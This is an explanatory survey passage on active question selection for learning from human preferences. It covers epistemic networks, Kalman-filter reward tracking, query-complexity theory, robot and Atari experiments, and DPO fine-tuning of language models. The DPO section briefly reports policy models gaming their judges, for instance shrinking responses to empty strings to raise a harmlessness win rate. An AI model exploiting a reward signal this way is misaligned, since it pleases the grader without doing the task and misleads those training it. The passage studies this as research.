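The trained part starts near zero, so the output initially varies with *z* because of the fixed part. Training then uses the same data under many values of *z*. The trained part learns to cancel the random variation where data exist, so the outputs there converge, but the variation remains where data are missing. The large network processes each input only once, and trying many values of *z* then takes little extra computation. In a simple linear case, this procedure provably approaches the exact posterior as the index *z* gets longer.

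They tested the epinet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a pretrained network whose weights they left unchanged. Its joint predictions were much better than those of a 100-member ensemble, although the whole system was smaller than two members of that ensemble. Its predictions for single images hardly changed. The better joint predictions matter for selecting queries, because only joint predictions separate ignorance from ambiguity. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports far better joint predictions than ensembles, with little more computation than the original network. Neither test involved human preferences, though *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) uses epinets to choose training examples for a language model.

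An epinet normally takes the large network's internal features as input, so it cannot distinguish two trajectories whose features are identical. Their scores match for every *z*, and the system shows no uncertainty about whether they are equally good. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues reduced this risk by feeding the image directly into some of the fixed random part. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that epistemic networks may still be overconfident far from the training data, as ensembles are.

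### Tracking a few directions with a Kalman filter

Zhou and Biyik keep a single reward model and track the uncertainty in its weights along only a limited number of directions. Their main network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between them. A Gaussian distribution over just these weights would need a covariance matrix with nearly 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce the distribution to 200 dimensions, which shrinks the matrix to 40,000 entries.

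The method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. The program trains the network briefly on eight comparisons and saves its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. It finds the main directions in which the weights moved. From then on, weights can change only by some combination *v* of these directions: weights = A × v + final saved weights, where the table A holds the directions.
3. It draws 100 samples of *v* from its current belief, turns each into a complete reward model, and picks the query with the highest information gain.
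4. After the answer, it updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter and returns to step 3.

A Kalman filter revises a bell-shaped belief one measurement at a time. The extended version handles curved relationships, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, by treating them as straight lines near the current estimate. The update is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − predicted probability)

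The answer is 1 if the person prefers *a* and 0 otherwise. K is large when the belief is uncertain and the predicted probability is sensitive to the weights. The program can then discard the answer, whereas the other methods in the study refit their models to every answer so far.

The shortcut distorts the system's confidence. Suppose the only unknown is the gap in utility between two trajectories, with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. The predicted probability is then 0.5, so the answer has the variance of a coin flip, 0.25. An update using that figure would lower the variance of the gap to 0.80. Zhou and Biyik set the noise variance to 0.07 for every query, which lowers it to 0.53, so the filter becomes confident too fast on close pairs. It also updates too little on surprising answers. If the filter had assigned the person's answer a 1% chance, its estimate would move by about 0.15,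 while an exact calculation would move the most probable value by almost 1. The filter adds a little uncertainty after every answer, which partly offsets these effects, and Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. The filter also cannot represent uncertainty about directions outside the chosen 200.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and mazes. A program answered 60 questions per run and got about 5–15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik then measured how much probability each learned utility assigned to the answers on 3,000 test queries. With actively chosen questions, PreferenceEKF significantly outperformed a five-member ensemble, a Laplace approximation, and dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. It roughly tied with Monte Carlo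 sampling of the network's last layer, which took 780 minutes compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF.

The filter's probabilities were also more reliable. In a detailed test on one walking task, the filter had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. It came second to the ensemble with chosen questions on the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

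Choosing questions contributed much less to the improvement than learning better from each answer. On the study's summary measure of learning speed, chosen questions improved the ensemble by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF with chosen questions still led the ensemble by 0.05, so it would have kept most of that lead with random ones. Policies trained on the learned utilities behaved similarly whichever method was used, so PreferenceEKF's advantage did not carry over to behaviour.

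PreferenceEKF avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, but it has not solved the problem that Gleave and Irving found in pretrained models. For tasks with camera images, Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned a pretrained image network, froze it, and tracked uncertainty only in the small network that turned its features into a score. The filter's uncertainty estimate therefore does not account for anything the frozen network misses. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models, and they did not compare it with epistemic networks.

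When crowdsourced human answers replaced the simulated ones, every method predicted poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. This is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences. A model with a single utility function can only treat their disagreements as noise, even when knowing who answered would explain them.

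## How many comparisons are needed

APRIL learned simulated tasks from about 15 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 for each Atari game. No formula predicts these numbers exactly, but theory sets a lower limit and explains much of why real systems need more.

### The halving limit

Suppose a system considers *N* possible utilities, one of which is right. If the person never makes a mistake and every answer rules out half of the remaining utilities, the system finds the right one after log₂ *N* answers, or about 20 for a million utilities. Fixing ten weights to within one part in 100 means choosing among 100¹⁰ utilities, which takes about 66 answers. The number of answers grows in proportion to the number of weights, but making each weight ten times as precise adds only 3.3 answers per weight.

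Noise raises the number of comparisons needed because each answer carries less than one bit. If people choose wrongly 10% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so at least 125 answers are needed instead of 66. Answers about close pairs carry even less. When two utilities differ by only 0.2, an answer yields at most 0.007 bits about which trajectory is better, so it takes about 140 answers to get one bit.

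Halving also requires a query that splits the remaining utilities evenly, which may not exist because the system can only show behaviour it can produce. If each available query separates just one utility from the rest, finding the right one among 16 can take 15 answers instead of 4.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that the number of comparisons needed can be far higher. They analyse VPO, an algorithm for language models that favours responses whose quality is uncertain but could be high. Their example has three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline, which here is mostly the good response. If early queries happen to leave out the good response, the quality of the poor ones relative to it remains uncertain, so VPO produces them more often. Both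 responses in a query come from the current policy, so people keep comparing the two poor responses with each other.

The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from optimal for exp(*r*/β)/2 comparisons, where *r* is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. If *r*/β is 20, that is about 240 million. Always comparing new responses with those of a fixed, poor policy doesn't solve the problem, because the new response nearly always wins. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. They prove that, with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, this method's average loss per comparison shrinks roughly as 1/√*T* after *T* comparisons.

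### Fisher information

Counting halvings suits a finite list of utilities. For weights that can take any value, statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy answers determine an unknown number. With one unknown weight, a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model contributes

information = p(1 − p) × x²

Here *p* is the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, and *x* is the difference between the two trajectories' values of the feature that the weight multiplies. Information from separate answers adds up, and the typical error in the estimated weight is about 1/√(total information).

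The two factors pull in different directions. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the person is undecided, while x² is largest when the trajectories are very different. Suppose utility depends on a single feature whose true weight is 1:

| Difference in the feature | Chance of choosing the better trajectory | Information per answer | Answers needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 10,100 |
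| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 1,126 |

The best question here is one that people answer correctly 92% of the time. Closer pairs differ too little to reveal much, and people's answers about more distant pairs are predictable.

With several features, two runs can differ greatly and still be equally good. Suppose the delivery robot's true weight on bumps is −2. Two runs that differ by 2 metres and one bump are equally good, and so are two runs that differ by 10 metres and five bumps. The person is undecided both times, but the second comparison gives 25 times as much information about the weight. This assumes that people judge large trade-offs as reliably as small ones.

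When several weights are unknown, Fisher information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each weight, and a designer has to choose what to optimise. A *D-optimal* design maximises the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. If 20 equally informative answers each concern one of two weights, the determinant is largest with ten answers on each. It is zero if all 20 concern the same weight, because the other remains unknown. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's difference in utility. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a D-optimal design. Since *p* depends on the unknown weights, a program has to use its current estimate of them or leave out the factor that depends on *p*.

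### Guarantees for the worst case and for the task at hand

Most guarantees for active preference learning cover the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) summarises them as typically bounding the error after *T* answers by d/√T, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of features. In one common version, "error" means the largest loss on any prompt from following the learned utility instead of the true one. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many answers, and so does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles. These results assume that the utility is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry.

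A worst-case bound is the same for easy and hard tasks. Zhao and Jun prove the first bound on the number of answers that depends on the task itself. They assume the following:

- The system has a fixed list of pairs and can ask about any of them repeatedly.
- Utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the size of the feature differences is limited.
- Answers are noisy but follow a known formula, and no pair is exactly tied.
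- The system must predict the preferred item correctly for every pair, with a chosen level of confidence.

The main term in their bound is the hardness of the task:

hardness = min over allocations of [max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²]

An allocation divides the answers among the pairs, and a pair's gap is the difference in utility between its two options. A G-optimal design is based only on the variance. Dividing the variance by the squared gap shifts answers towards pairs with small gaps, where a small error can reverse the prediction.

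Suppose *d* pairs each test a different weight, and all have a gap of 1 except one, whose gap is ε. Zhao and Jun prove that always asking about the most uncertain pair takes about d/ε² answers, because every pair gets as many as the hardest one requires. A rule that takes the gaps into account needs about d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 answers against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all ten gaps were 0.1, both rules would need about 1,000. So the benefit of choosing questions depends on how much they differ in difficulty, which the worst-case bound can't show.

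The rule in this example is simple. For each pair, the program calculates

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

and asks about the pair with the highest value. A gap estimated at 2.0 ± 1.5 has a wide margin but is certainly positive, so it scores −0.5. A gap of 0.3 ± 0.6 could still have either sign, so it scores 0.3 and gets the next question.

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of answers needed by any method that meets the same standard of reliability. When no gap is larger than 2, the hardness is at most 1.2 times this limit, so the main term can't be improved much. However, the full bound is for a more complicated algorithm, which begins with a long warm-up and ends by repeating all the questions from its main phase. For ten features, 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula gives more than three million answers for the warm-up alone. The theory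 shows how the number of answers grows, but it can't be used to decide how many to collect.

The target is also stricter than good behaviour requires. Most of the answers go to resolving near-ties, where a wrong choice loses almost nothing. Zhao and Jun reply that a utility that only identifies the best response may still misrank the others.

### Robots and Atari games

Experiments with neural networks fall outside these assumptions. In the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time:

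1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the estimated utility.
2. The program cuts short clips from the recorded trajectories and shows pairs of them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell. The program discards pairs that the person can't compare.
3. An ensemble of three reward models trains on the answers. The program puts their outputs on the same scale and averages them.

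The program selects queries by drawing ten times as many random pairs as it needs and keeping those on which the reward models' predictions vary most. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of the untrained policy's behavior, and queries then became less frequent as training went on.

The researchers collected 700 human answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Most came from contractors, though one of the researchers answered for two robot tasks. They also ran the tasks and games with simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. In the robot tasks, human answers usually ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most games, human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

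Training on human answers sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, a system exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it can learn little from the game's own score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the score by the same type of algorithm. But in Q\*bert, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

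Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. The comparison used 700 simulated answers for each robot task, averaged over five runs, and 5,500 for each game, averaged over three. Christiano and colleagues call the disagreement rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. With so few runs, small differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

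Clip length had a clearer effect. Single frames of the robot tasks would have required many more comparisons than clips to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) went back to random queries because ensemble disagreement had not improved on them and had slowed down training. Starting from human demonstrations did reduce the number of answers needed, and typically halved the human time required for the same performance. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 answers with demonstrations produced a better player than 6,800 without them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, preferences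 alone led to no progress; comparing more clips doesn't help if none of them contains useful behaviour.

### PEBBLE and B-Pref

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gets varied behaviour without demonstrations. Before asking any questions, the robot practises reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Its reward for each state is the logarithm of the distance from that state to one of its nearest neighbours among earlier states. The first clips therefore show a range of movements instead of random twitching. PEBBLE also reuses old experience after re-scoring it with the latest utility.

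With 1,400 simulated answers per task, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, choosing the queries with the most ensemble disagreement or the least predictable answers worked better than choosing at random. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots, how queries were chosen made no difference. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, which favours choosing queries with the least predictable answers.

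The researchers also answered queries themselves. They used 50 queries to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, while Christiano and colleagues, who also gave their own answers, had used 900. Nobody compared the two methods side by side on this task or scored the quality of the flips. The researchers used another 200 queries to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. With the standard hand-written reward, it had earned top scores by hopping on one leg.

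Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test such methods with less perfect teachers. It has six simulated teachers:

- *Oracle* always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.
- *Stoc* answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- *Mistake* gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- *Skip* declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- *Equal* calls a tie when the rewards are close.
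- *Myopic* gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the first counts less than 1% as much as the last.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method on two walking tasks, with up to 2,000 answers, and on two robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 or 20,000. At four seconds each, 20,000 answers would take a person 22 hours.

Both methods often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the teachers that give wrong answers. On Quadruped, they learned more from Skip and Equal than from Oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the clips are almost equally good.

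B-Pref also compared selection rules for PEBBLE on Quadruped. The two best rules were choosing the queries with the most ensemble disagreement and choosing those with the least predictable answers. Coverage, a rule that spreads queries over different kinds of behaviour, did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, the two best rules received more ties than the others but still produced better walking. A tie is informative if the reward model had predicted a clear winner, or if its members had predicted different winners.

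| Study | Simulated answers per task | Answers from real people per task | Chosen queries compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 350–1,400 for robots, up to 5,500 for games | 700 for robots, 5,500 for games | Worse on some tasks |
| Ibarz and colleagues | About 1,100–6,800 | 3,400 or 6,800 | No better |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | 400–1,400 for walking and running | 50–200, from the researchers | Better on Quadruped, no different on Walker and Cheetah |
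| Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* | 500–2,000 for walking, 10,000–20,000 for robot arms | None | Better on Quadruped for two rules |

*PEBBLE*, *B-Pref* and the 2017 study all tested query selection with simulated answers. Their human experiments show that people can train these systems, but not that query selection saves people any work.

### Where these benchmarks stand now

PEBBLE is still a common starting point. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, with queries chosen by ensemble disagreement and a limit of 20,000 answers. *SENIOR* (2025) adds its own query selection method to PEBBLE and tests it on six robot-arm tasks. *PB²* (2025) uses the walking tasks and some navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 queries. Both rely on simulated teachers that follow the true reward.

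The evidence for choosing queries by uncertainty remains modest. *LEMUR* (2026), which introduces a method for combining the preferences of teachers who disagree, compared random queries with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing the uncertain pairs gave a small gain, and random queries achieved most of the possible return. How much behaviour each query showed mattered much more, in line with the 2017 results on clip length.

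One possible reason that choosing queries helps only a little is that a query can be informative about behaviour the policy will never use. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes QPA, an algorithm that addresses this by matching its queries to the current policy.

Other researchers try to avoid most of the questions. *PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences learned on earlier tasks to new ones, where it generates its own answers. On two sets of robot-arm tasks and one of walking tasks, it outperformed methods trained on human or simulated answers without asking anyone about the new task, though it still needs someone to supply preferences for the earlier tasks. *UBP2* (2026) handles the case where no earlier data exist. It uses a learned model of the environment to plan towards behaviour it is uncertain about.

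### When each answer takes two minutes

Choosing questions well matters more when each answer takes more time and effort. For example, a person has to walk with a powered walking aid to compare two of its settings. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated this kind of problem with 30 artificial users, allowing two minutes per query. The system isn't given information in advance about how a setting will affect a user's body, so it learns both which outcomes each setting produces and which outcomes the user prefers at the same time.

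They compared random queries, information gain and a new *lookahead* rule. For each setting it might try, the lookahead rule simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models, and calculates how much this would reduce uncertainty about other settings that the user might find about as good as the last one. With eight outcomes to learn about, reducing prediction errors to 10% took 958 queries with random selection, 563 with information gain and 413 with lookahead. Lookahead would save a real person 18 hours compared with random queries, but would still take nearly 14 hours. Most of that time goes on comparing pairs with nearly equal utility. When the test left out those pairs, about 50 queries were enough.

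Every rule needed more queries with noise, but the relative advantage of choosing queries grew. Park and Collins attribute the larger advantage to how information gain, which is also part of the lookahead score, discounts noise. Experiments with a perfect teacher may therefore understate the value of rules like these.

Well-chosen queries did not make up for an overly simple reward model. When the reward model was a weighted sum of the outcomes, its error levelled off above 10% even though the lookahead rule chose the queries, whereas a Gaussian process kept improving.

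Information gain also lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to choose queries in regions with little data, where the plausible utilities disagreed only because each extrapolated differently. Lookahead kept its advantage at every number tested.

After 1,000 queries, information gain and lookahead found about equally good settings when every setting was available. Park and Collins then restricted four of the eight controls in 210 different ways, as a new device or a safety rule might, and lookahead chose the best settings overall. The error increased sharply when the system didn't measure outcomes that the users cared about, while measuring irrelevant ones did only modest harm.

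## Does choosing questions help language models?

A person testing a walking aid needs minutes to compare two settings. A language model can write 16 responses to a prompt in seconds, which makes 120 possible pairs. A system that learns from text comparisons therefore has a very large number of possible queries. For each query, it has to choose a prompt and two of the sampled responses to show.

Early results were mixed. In Gleave and Irving's test on summaries, no selection rule significantly beat random choice. Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reached high performance with far fewer queries. Their best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward models and shows the response each one scores highest. Only the reward model learned from the answers, while the language model stayed fixed. Several studies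 from 2026 train a language model on the answers, and their results still conflict on whether choosing questions helps.

### Separating online updates from chosen pairs

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Google's Gemma language model with nine billion weights. A simulator took the place of people. It used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human choices, to score both responses. It then drew an answer at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Answers arrived in batches of 64, each about a different prompt. The researchers compared four algorithms:

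1. *Offline:* The original language model writes all the responses. The program fits a reward model to all the answers, then trains the language model.
2. *Periodic:* After every 400 batches, or 25,600 answers, the program retrains both models from their starting points on everything collected so far. The improved language model writes the next responses.
3. *Online:* The program adjusts both models after every batch. The latest language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them drawn at random.
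4. *Information-directed exploration:* The program updates both models in the same way as the online algorithm, but chooses which two of the 16 responses to show.

The program chooses pairs by the variance rule that Gleave and Irving had tried, but applies it to an epistemic network with 100 small ensemble members. It shows the two responses for which the members' predicted probabilities vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

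Asghari and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,000 new prompts and measured how often the simulator preferred its response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 answers, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000.

That tenfold saving combines two changes. The first, from offline to online training, changes which model writes the responses and how often the models learn. The second, from online training to information-directed exploration, mainly changes how pairs are picked, so the online algorithm serves as the random baseline. The information-directed version also has a larger output network, but adding one did not improve the other algorithms. Both periodic and online training did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did better still. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and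 Training-Free MTP*, also says the curves show that updating more often helps but does not close the gap.

Choosing pairs helped in this experiment, on top of the benefit of online updates. But Asghari and colleagues report a saving only for the full method compared with offline training, so the tenfold figure overstates the value of choosing questions. Online training also needed a small constant added to its training signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it.

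The paper's other headline figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted this curve to the results of offline training and of information-directed exploration:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. A larger *b* means faster improvement. If two algorithms have different values of *b*, the saving in answers from using the faster one grows without limit. A tenfold saving at 20,000 answers and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that *b* is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for the offline algorithm. On the same curves, the saving at ten million answers would be about 15,000-fold. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the thousandfold figure assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape for 5,000 times as many answers.

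The simulator also made learning easier than it would be with people. Its answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and came from a single consistent scorer, which also judged the results. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with answers from many real people, choosing questions no longer helped.

### Random pairs in direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the utility of a response *y* by how much more likely the language model has become to write it:

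U(y) = β × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

π(y) is the probability that the current model writes the response, and π₀(y) is the probability that a fixed copy of the starting model does. The constant β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The program puts these utilities into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and increases it by adjusting the language model itself.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one. The gap in utility is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the winner is only 53%. Further training widens this gap. In *online* DPO, the current model generates new responses throughout training.

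*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and chosen pairs in online DPO. The researchers trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. Other models answered the queries: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety-focused one (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers ran each combination three times.

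Their selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the lowest average log-probability, a sign of uncertainty about what to write. From those prompts, it picks the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO utility. A large gap means that the model already predicts the winner with confidence. The answer changes the model a lot if that prediction is wrong, but such a pair would usually rank low on information gain. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement among plausible reward models.

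Random pairs led to a higher average win rate against the starting model than chosen pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With the three GPT-5 judges and the largest language model, random pairs gave win rates of 53–58% and chosen pairs 49–52%, so chosen pairs barely improved the model by these judges' ratings.

The researchers also measured changes in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the models had lost general abilities. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percentage points:

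| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, DeBERTa | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
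| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Win rates could rise while the model's responses deteriorated. When Beaver judged Gemma 2B for harmlessness, the average length of a sample of responses fell from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, which may be why a safety-focused judge preferred it. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa responded with a remark about an election.

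Gemma 2B on the harmlessness task is the clearest case in which choosing pairs seemed to prevent a collapse. Oh and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may make fragile training more stable, even if not more efficient. The evidence for this is thin. With Beaver as judge, the three runs with random pairs had an average loss of 9.55 points and a standard deviation of 15.90, which fits one run losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing regardless of how its pairs were selected, all three runs with chosen pairs would still avoid collapse 30% of the time.

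Chosen pairs did not always prevent a collapse either. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations when pairs were random and in three when they were chosen. In the Llama example in the table, it fell that much only with chosen pairs.

Choosing questions also made each training cycle about 20 times as long. Generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra computing might be worthwhile if experts gave the answers and the system needed fewer of them, but here it brought no consistent improvement. The study does not show whether a different selection rule or a much larger model would change that result.

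### When both responses are good

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, gave their selection rules much more varied responses to choose from. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble estimated the quality of each response and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two. A large language model then scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average score was marked as preferred. Each rule produced about 60,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO.

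Three of the rules, double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB and InfoMax, came from research on *dueling bandits*, where a learner repeatedly shows two options and sees which one wins. The learner usually tries to show poor options as rarely as possible. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any rival, then pairs it with its toughest rival. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities.

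Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs of responses that are likely to differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling also draws two plausible reward models, but pairs the response that one scores highest with the response that the other scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Gain of fine-tuned model | Gain of reward model |
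|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely favourites | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely best and a likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

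The gains are improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model's gain is averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice because, as designed, they found good responses and compared them with each other. The winner was therefore only slightly better than the loser, and DPO learned to favour one good response and avoid another. InfoMax also produced a worse fine-tuned model than random choice, although its reward model was about as good. The same explanation doesn't apply to InfoMax, because it ignores the quality of responses.

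Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the contrast rules gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly, and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match those trained on the full datasets collected without active selection. The rules mainly reduced the amount of labeling needed, since 30 models still had to respond to every prompt.

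It is less clear whether better questions helped the fine-tuned model. The study also tested DeltaQwen, which asks no questions and always treats the response of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as better than that of one with 0.6 billion. DeltaQwen gave the fine-tuned model the largest average gain, 0.137, mostly because of one benchmark. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from pairing a strong response with a weak one, whether or not a judge decides which is better. DeltaQwen did much worse than random choice at training a reward model, with a gain of only 0.100. It also fell behind when the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods, while the contrast rules still did well.

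### Human answers and close calls

Zhao and Jun's rule favours nearly the opposite kind of pair, one for which the system is still uncertain which response is better. The responses in these pairs are often close in quality. They tested the rule on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains recorded human choices. They left a two-billion-weight version of Gemma unchanged and learned only a weighted sum of its internal features. The program requested answers in batches of 50, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the data.

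Zhao and Jun's rule gave more accurate predictions of people's choices on new pairs than random selection and four other rules, and it did well throughout. A D-optimal design learned quickly at first but then stalled, because it didn't use the answers to choose the next questions. Asking about the pair with the smallest estimated gap was slow at first, when the estimates were poor, but nearly caught up later.

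They also tested whether the learned utility could pick good responses. Another language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the learned utility picked one, and two large reward models scored it. The researchers compared the rules by how much each improved on a random pick. For example, if a random response scores 10, a gain of 2.2 points is a 10% improvement over a rival rule's gain of 2. Zhao and Jun's rule beat all five alternatives under both reward models, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

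This is direct evidence that choosing questions can help with real human answers. But the experiment used a simple reward model and did not train a language model on it. Each pair also had only one recorded answer, so the program could not ask again about a close comparison to average out mistakes. Each prompt came with one fixed pair, so choosing a pair also meant choosing a prompt.

### Choosing which prompts need an answer

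*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) gets outside answers only for prompts on which its ensemble disagrees, and supplies its own answers for the rest. The current language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of the ensemble's 20 members votes for the best one. AERO measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all 20 members choose the same response and rises as the votes spread out. It divides each batch of 128 prompts into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups, placing the boundary where it best separates the two.

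For prompts in the high group, the program picks a random ensemble member and takes its favourite response. It then finds the response that the ensemble disagrees about most when comparing it with that favourite, and shows both to a judge. It skips pairs for which the members themselves are typically unsure, with predictions between about 29% and 71%. For prompts in the low group, the ensemble picks the pair it is most confident about and labels the winner itself. In a check of 6,381 of these labels, 76% agreed with the judge. The language model trains on both kinds of label using DPO, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's labels, so it isn't trained on its own mistakes.

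AERO outscored ordinary online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a reference response. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights got a length-corrected score of 15.3% when trained with AERO using 31,500 outside answers, and 12.9% when trained with online DPO using 64,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing questions, because online DPO sampled only two responses per prompt and had no answers from an ensemble.

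A second experiment better isolates the effect of choosing prompts. Singhal and colleagues sent the same average proportion of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, keeping everything else the same. Choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of answers both versions reached, and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. Both versions selected pairs in the same way, so the experiment doesn't test whether choosing pairs helps.

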